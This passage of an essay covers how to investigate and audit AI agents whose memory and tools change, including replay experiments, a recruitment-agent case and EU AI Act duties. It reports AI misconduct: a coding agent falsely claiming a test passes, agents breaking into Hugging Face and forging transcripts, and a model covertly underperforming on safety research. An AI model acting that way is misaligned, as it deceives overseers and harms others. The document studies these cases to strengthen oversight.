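They describe a coding agent that has to repair a failing test. The agent finds that an expiry-time check uses `<` where it needs `<=`, and fixes it. A different test failure follows, so the agent edits the file again, accidentally restores the original `<`, and reports success without rerunning the test. Each call could look reasonable to someone grading it separately. The profile would have low scores for temporal continuity, adaptive interaction and context sensitivity, which points to memory, planning and control flow.

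This is still a proposal. Upreti and colleagues invented the case, estimated their example profiles, and left building a working benchmark to future work. The criteria overlap, so a single mistake in this case lowers three scores. A low score for temporal continuity also can't show whether an agent stored a fact badly or failed to retrieve it. An agent's overall profile is an average over many tasks, so it can show which mistakes the agent tends to make, but finding out why it restored the `<` still requires examining that run.

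A structured analysis of that run would label each step with its purpose, much as plan-compliance metrics do, and with what the agent read and changed. If the labels included the line as it stood after each edit, it would be easy to see that the `<` had come back. In the three-call example, the same kind of record would link Friday's warning to Wednesday's rewrite and Monday's error. It would show the order of events and where each piece of text came from, but not whether the agent would have acted differently without the warning.

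### Replaying a run with one thing changed

Replay can test that. The form that takes the least compute repeats a single call from its saved context with one passage altered. If a researcher restores the words "until the disk is replaced" to Friday's warning and the agent now checks the disk and regenerates the data, then Wednesday's shortening was part of the cause. As in the swap test, the researcher needs many runs with both the original and the altered context.

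A longer version restarts the agent from an earlier point and lets everything afterward change. If Monday's command succeeds instead of failing, the agent never writes the warning, and later calls receive different notes. This measures the full effect of the disk error, including effects through passages that nobody thought to edit. It also takes much more work, because the researcher has to restore the files, tools and notes as they were on Monday.

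An altered result can also make the run inconsistent. If a tool reports that it regenerated the data but a later command shows no free space, the agent may respond to the contradiction. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that more capable models are getting better at spotting inconsistent tool responses and artificial data, so a change in behaviour during replay might come from the model suspecting a test. Descriptions of its activations could help detect this suspicion if researchers compare them across the original and altered runs and don't rely on any single description.

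### When the text leaves out the reason

People who analyse trajectories usually read what the agent wrote, which may be incomplete or falsified. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The outside investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board, as Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable*. METR found that agents had successfully made small alterations to roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it couldn't rule out better forgeries that it had failed to detect. The published reports don't mention any analysis of activations, and METR couldn't query the main model involved.

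Henry argues that the model looked unreadable because nobody had tried to read it. That may be too hopeful, since he also notes that tools for reading an episode like this one are still at an early stage. A copy of the transcript that the agents can't edit would have removed one source of doubt without any interpretability work.

Reading an agent's transcript wouldn't reveal its reason if the agent never wrote it down. OpenAI researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was adding unnecessary steps and abandoning working solutions during safety research. According to OpenAI's report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, most of these sessions contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

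The researchers then gave Astra matched coding tasks, framed either as safety research or as improving capabilities. It met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. Telling it to be careful made the gap 50% larger. As in a replay, the researchers changed only the text and compared behaviour, and they found a cause that was missing from the written reasoning.

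They don't show how the framing had this effect. Marcus Williams, whom thezvi also quotes, suggests that Astra may find the tasks suspicious but not want to refuse openly. Deliberate sabotage would produce much the same outward behavior. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to look inside the network at the point where the two versions diverge. An explanation may therefore need both methods even when all the relevant text is in one context.

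### From the action back to the note

The two kinds of research fit together if an investigator works backwards from the action.

1. Save every context, output and tool result where the agent can't change it, and record which call or program wrote each stored passage.
2. Replay the call that produced the action, changing one passage at a time, until a change reliably alters the action.
3. Study the network's activations in the original and altered versions, to see how it used the passage.
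4. Look up which call wrote that passage. Go to that call and repeat from step 2, with the passage as the thing to explain.
5. Stop on reaching text that came from a user, a tool or another outside source. If no change to the context makes a difference, look to the weights and the training data, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with the Russian replies.

For Friday's missing command, step 2 finds the short warning and step 4 leads to Wednesday's call. Replaying that call with a looser word limit shows whether the limit caused the condition to be dropped. Tracing the original warning leads to Monday's call and the disk error, where the search ends. The problem can be fixed by correcting the note, without changing the network.

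The second step can be slow with a long context. If exactly one of 64 passages is responsible, an investigator can find it in six rounds by changing half of the remaining candidates each time. This search can fail when two passages each support the same action. Circuit tracing can suggest which passages to try first and which pairs to change together.

The fourth step depends on the harness. If it keeps only the latest version of the notes, Wednesday's rewrite has erased Monday's wording, and the investigator can't trace the chain back to the disk. With Codex's encrypted summaries, an outside investigator might find that a summary affects an action but be unable to tell which earlier event was responsible.

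## Auditing agents whose memory and tools change

An auditor has to judge in advance whether an agent is fit for use, unlike an investigator, who works backwards from something the agent has already done. By the time anyone relies on the auditor's judgement, the agent may have different notes and tools.

An audit of the network tests the trained model in contexts the auditor chooses, and may also use probes or other readings of its activations. An audit of the running agent tests the network together with the agent's harness, tools and permissions, and a copy of its memory from a particular day.

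| | Audit of the network | Audit of the running agent |
|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | Weights and a set of test contexts | Weights, harness, tools, permissions and a snapshot of memory |
| Tested | Outputs, and sometimes activations, in those contexts | Whole tasks, including tool calls and what the agent saves |
| Can certify | Abilities and tendencies that the network brings to any agent built on it | How this agent behaves in this configuration, and limits that its software enforces |
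| Goes out of date when | The developer changes the weights | Anyone changes the weights, harness, tools or permissions, or the memory changes enough to matter |

The network audit lasts longer because it covers less. Suppose a network makes a serious mistake in a fraction $a$ of ordinary contexts and a fraction $f$ of contexts that contain a false note. If a share $s$ of its contexts contain one, its overall failure rate is

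$$r = (1-s)\,a + s f$$

Suppose an agent fails in $a = 0.1\%$ of contexts without a false note and $f = 60\%$ of contexts with one. An audit that includes no false notes measures a failure rate of 0.1%. Once $s = 5\%$ of the agent's contexts contain a false note, the rate is about 3.1%, although the weights haven't changed. An auditor could have estimated $f$ by planting false notes, but no test of the network can measure $s$, because it depends on what the agent has stored since the audit.

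The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that an evaluation of a model with frozen weights stays valid until the next version. It separates memory from learning that changes the weights, because people can delete a harmful document but don't know how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a network. That is a good reason to worry more about changing weights. But in the experiments with outdated memories, behaviour changed greatly while the weights stayed the same, so an evaluation of an agent can become invalid even if the evaluation of its network is still valid.

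That article's proposals for models that keep learning suit agents with notes fairly well. They include limiting how far a model may drift before someone tests it again, logging every update, and separating the parts that can change from those that can't. These are easier to apply to notes than to weights, since an ordinary program can list every line that differs between two versions of a text file.

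### A month in a recruitment office

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests a network and finds that it applies job criteria accurately and treats similar applicants alike. A software company builds a recruitment agent on the network, and an employer starts using it on day 1. At that point, the agent has an empty notes file and can only read applications and draft a shortlist for a recruiter.

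On day 9, a manager tells the agent that applicants for one warehouse job need a forklift licence. The agent saves the note "Warehouse applicants need a forklift licence", which isn't true of all warehouse jobs. On day 20, the employer gives the agent a tool for sending rejection emails. On day 30, the agent handles a vacancy for packers at another warehouse. The advertisement doesn't ask for a licence, but the agent follows its note and rejects 60 applicants who don't have one.

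| Audit | Would it have caught the problem? |
|---|---|
| Network, before release | No, because the note didn't exist. Tests with planted notes could have shown that the network tends to follow false ones |
| Network, repeated on day 30 | No. The weights and tests are the same, so the results would be too, apart from chance |
| Running agent, day 1 | Not this note or the email tool. It could have found that the agent turns single instructions into general rules and that nobody checks them |
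| Running agent, day 20, with its current notes | Yes, if the auditor compared the notes with their sources or tried a warehouse vacancy that needs no licence |
| Running agent, day 20, with its notes cleared | Probably not |

Clearing the notes would have removed what needed testing here, even though it makes tests easier to repeat. The note did less damage before day 20 because a recruiter saw each shortlist and might have questioned it. The employer could have reviewed the email tool alone and found nothing wrong. An annual audit would have come too late, so it makes more sense to audit again whenever someone adds a tool that can act on what the agent has stored.

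The network audit would work better for some other problems. If the network ranked applicants lower because of a career break, every employer using it would be affected, and the developer could test for this by running thousands of matched applications. One employer's agent might not handle enough applications for anyone to notice the pattern.

Some guarantees survive changes in memory. If the harness blocks each rejection until a recruiter approves it, it will do so whatever the agent's notes contain, until someone changes the harness or the permissions. An auditor can confirm this by reading the code and trying to get round the block. A companion report on agents in Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) recommends approval steps of this kind for high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also recommends giving an agent only the permissions its current task needs, so the employer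 might allow it to email applicants for only some vacancies.

An approval step does not guarantee that a person has reviewed what they approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that agents generate actions and outputs faster than people can meaningfully review them. A recruiter with 60 rejections to check before lunch may approve them all. Each rejection would also look reasonable, because many warehouse jobs do require a licence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) points out that warning signals can appear only in aggregate or be spread across parts of a system. Here, the evidence is spread across an advertisement on the employer's website, a line in the notes and a batch of sent emails.

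### Who can see what

In this case three organisations hold different parts of the agent.

| | Model developer | Software company | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and activations | Yes | No | No |
| Harness and tool definitions | Only what appears in a context | Yes | Settings only |
| Contexts sent to the network | Yes, if it runs the network, though a contract may forbid keeping them | Usually | Only if the product provides logs |
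| Notes file | Only the lines loaded into a context | If it hosts the file | Yes |
| Whether a note is true | No | No | Yes |
| What happened to applicants | No | Rarely | Yes |

The developer wouldn't learn about the forklift note by testing the network's weights. Even if the developer read every context, the note would look like any other instruction from an employer, because only the employer knows that packers don't need a licence. The employer can correct the note, but it can't examine the activations to find out why the network followed the note over the advertisement, or whether other notes would have the same effect.

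Access isn't always this divided. A company that develops a network and also hosts the agent, as Anthropic does with its managed agents, may have access to almost everything except knowledge of the customer's business. A deployer that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has the weights and the memory, but it usually lacks the training data and may have nobody who can interpret activations.

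Singapore AISI divides the work similarly. Model developers should tell others when they change a model significantly. Agent developers should build logs that capture inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. Deployers should monitor those logs and protect them from tampering. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep their records consistent.

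Singapore AISI also wants logs to capture how retrieved information influences decisions. A log alone isn't enough, because an auditor has to replay the run without the forklift note to find out whether the note changed the decision.

The log also has to contain the exact text the model received. tianpan.co's *Agent Incident Forensics* (2026), an engineering blog post, warns that harnesses shorten and summarize conversations, so the transcript a company stores may not match that text. An employer that replays a stored transcript could therefore fail to reproduce the rejections and wrongly conclude that they were a one-off.

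Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that existing incident reporting relies on public data and so leaves out sensitive records such as an agent's reasoning or browsing history. They want developers and deployers to keep activity logs, system documentation and information about tools, and to share these with investigators on request.

During the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents shared information on a common message board, so METR had to read more than any one agent's record for its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Arnold and Llerena report in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and that OpenAI revealed five days later that its agents were responsible.

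### What auditors and investigators need

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) treats an agent's memory as a separate source of evidence, alongside its behaviour, its written reasoning, its activations and training for honesty. The report is based on the UK AI Security Institute's interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities about how people audit models, monitor them and investigate incidents.

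Memory is useful evidence at present because agents mostly store it as text. In a summary of the report, Taylor recommends that developers keep storing it as text where possible. The employer in the example could find the forklift note by opening a file. If the agent had stored the same rule as a list of numbers that only the network could interpret, the employer would have had to infer it from the rejections. If agents begin to learn by updating their weights during use, an audit of the network will go out of date as quickly as an audit of the running agent.

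The report also recommends logs detailed enough for people to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour. Logs alone may not be enough, because reproducing the behaviour also requires the same version of the network, which the developer may withdraw before the investigation is finished. Taylor lists incident response, logging and reproducibility among the neglected areas of oversight research.

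Another recommendation is that developers state which properties their safety arguments depend on and forecast whether those properties will last, so that the arguments do not "silently expire". On day 1, the employer might have argued that the agent was safe because it could only draft shortlists. That stopped being true on day 20, but nothing in the notes, the weights or the earlier audit would have alerted anyone. If the employer had written the assumption next to the list of permitted tools, whoever connected the email tool would have had a reason to check it.

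These recommendations are the institute's own, and the experts may not all endorse them. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that some experts are more optimistic than others that developers can prevent harm by monitoring actions and blocking or reversing suspicious ones. If this is enough, an employer that deploys an agent can manage most of the risk with good logs and approval steps, without seeing the weights. If it isn't, the employer also needs evidence about the network that only the developer can produce.

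### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act draws a similar line between models and systems. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many kinds of system. *Article 3*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines an AI system as one that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs "that can influence physical or virtual environments". The definition allows for a system that adapts after deployment, which describes an agent with notes quite well. *Recital 97* explains that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

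The Act also distinguishes providers from deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops a model or system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name, while a deployer uses a system under its own authority. In the recruitment case, the developer is the model's provider, the software company is the system's provider, and the employer is the deployer.

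Chapter V of the Act covers general-purpose models. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024) explains that this chapter doesn't cover the systems companies build on them. Those systems fall under the Act's rules for AI systems, and the heaviest duties apply only to high-risk ones. Recruitment is listed as a high-risk use, but ordinary software repair is not.

| | General-purpose AI model | High-risk AI system |
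|---|---|---|
| Closest equivalent here | Network | Running agent |
| Main duties | The provider documents the model, informs companies that build on it, has a copyright policy and publishes a summary of the training content. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also test it, reduce those risks and report serious incidents | The provider manages risks, builds in automatic logging and makes human oversight possible. The deployer monitors the system in use and keeps the logs it controls, normally for at least six months |
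| Dates | Since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

The later dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. As of December 2026, the law already requires the developer to document its network, but the logging duties that would help someone trace the forklift note do not take effect for another year.

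Under the amended Act, agents already on the market when these duties start have to comply only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A month of new notes probably doesn't count as a significant design change, but adding a tool that sends rejections might. If notes don't count, an agent could accumulate them for years without having to comply, even though its behaviour had changed a great deal.

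Supervision is also divided. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Since the amendment, it also supervises most systems built on such a model if the same company or corporate group provides both. Otherwise, national authorities supervise the system. In the recruitment case, the developer and the software company are separate, so the AI Office would supervise the model and a national authority would supervise the agent.

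Even if one company made both, the national authority would still supervise the employer, which holds the notes. The AI Office can order the companies it supervises to give it access to their systems and keep relevant data. It would need help from national authorities to get records held by an outside deployer, and the amended Act requires those authorities to help.

The Act does require companies to share some information with each other. EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency, lists the Act's annexes, which specify one set of model documentation for authorities and another for businesses that build on the model. Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of tools and components to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. The European Union amendment made breaches of this requirement punishable by fines.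 These rules would help the software company learn about the network and the email tool, but they don't give the model's developer a matching right to see the employer's notes.

### The case against auditing whole systems

An audit of one network is useful for every agent built on it, but an audit of one employer's recruitment agent may be of little use to another employer. System audits can therefore cost a lot for each agent they cover. In METR's investigation, which is an extreme case, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 in API credits (payment for calls to AI models). They still lacked some of the relevant records and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

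Rare failures also take many runs to find. If an agent fails in a fraction $p$ of its runs, the chance of seeing at least one failure in $n$ independent runs is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

An auditor needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in a hundred runs, and about 3,000 for one that happens once in a thousand. Repeating that many runs every time the agent saves a note would be impractical.

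But an auditor doesn't have to repeat everything. On day 20 the employer could have read the short notes file in a few minutes and tested the agent with a handful of old vacancies. These checks wouldn't find every rare failure, but they would target what had changed. The software company could do the expensive testing once for all its customers, planting false notes to find out how the harness and network handle them. Each employer could then check its own notes.

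Automatic monitoring can cover some of the time between audits, but the monitors also need maintenance. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, which reports on how AI companies monitor their internal coding agents, describes monitors that lag behind when a company changes the model.

An agent with 12 optional tools can be set up in $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ ways, even before counting differences in its notes. Software testers often deal with this problem by covering every pair of options instead of every combination. For 12 tools that are either on or off, seven well-chosen set-ups cover all four possibilities for every pair (both on, both off, and each one on without the other). These tests could miss a failure that requires three particular tools, and they don't help with notes, which can contain any text.

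A deployer only needs to audit the configuration it uses. On day 20, the recruitment agent had one notes file and a few tools, and the employer did not need to audit the other agents it could have built. The software company has hundreds of customers, so it faces the full range of configurations. It can narrow that range by limiting which tools customers may combine, or by requiring approval for certain actions regardless of what else is switched on.

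Privacy is a harder problem. A recruitment agent's memory may contain applicants' names, salaries and health problems, and its logs will contain much of the same information. The amended AI Act states that data protection law still applies to personal data processed under it, so an employer can't simply send everything to the developer or an outside auditor. Singapore AISI, citing Google's guidance, notes that attackers can target the logs.

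An auditor can often work without taking copies. The employer could run the auditor's tests on its own computers and hand over only the results, though the auditor would then have to trust the employer to run them properly. The employer could also replace personal details with invented ones. This may change how the agent behaves, so the auditor would need to compare its behavior on a few original and altered cases at the employer's premises.

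Deleting logs quickly protects applicants too, but it can remove evidence that an audit needs. The manager explained the licence requirement on day 9, three weeks before the rejections. If the employer deleted its logs after two weeks, it would still have the false note on day 30, but no record of the conversation that produced it. It could avoid this by keeping the manager's original sentence and the vacancy it referred to with each note. Neither contains information about an applicant.
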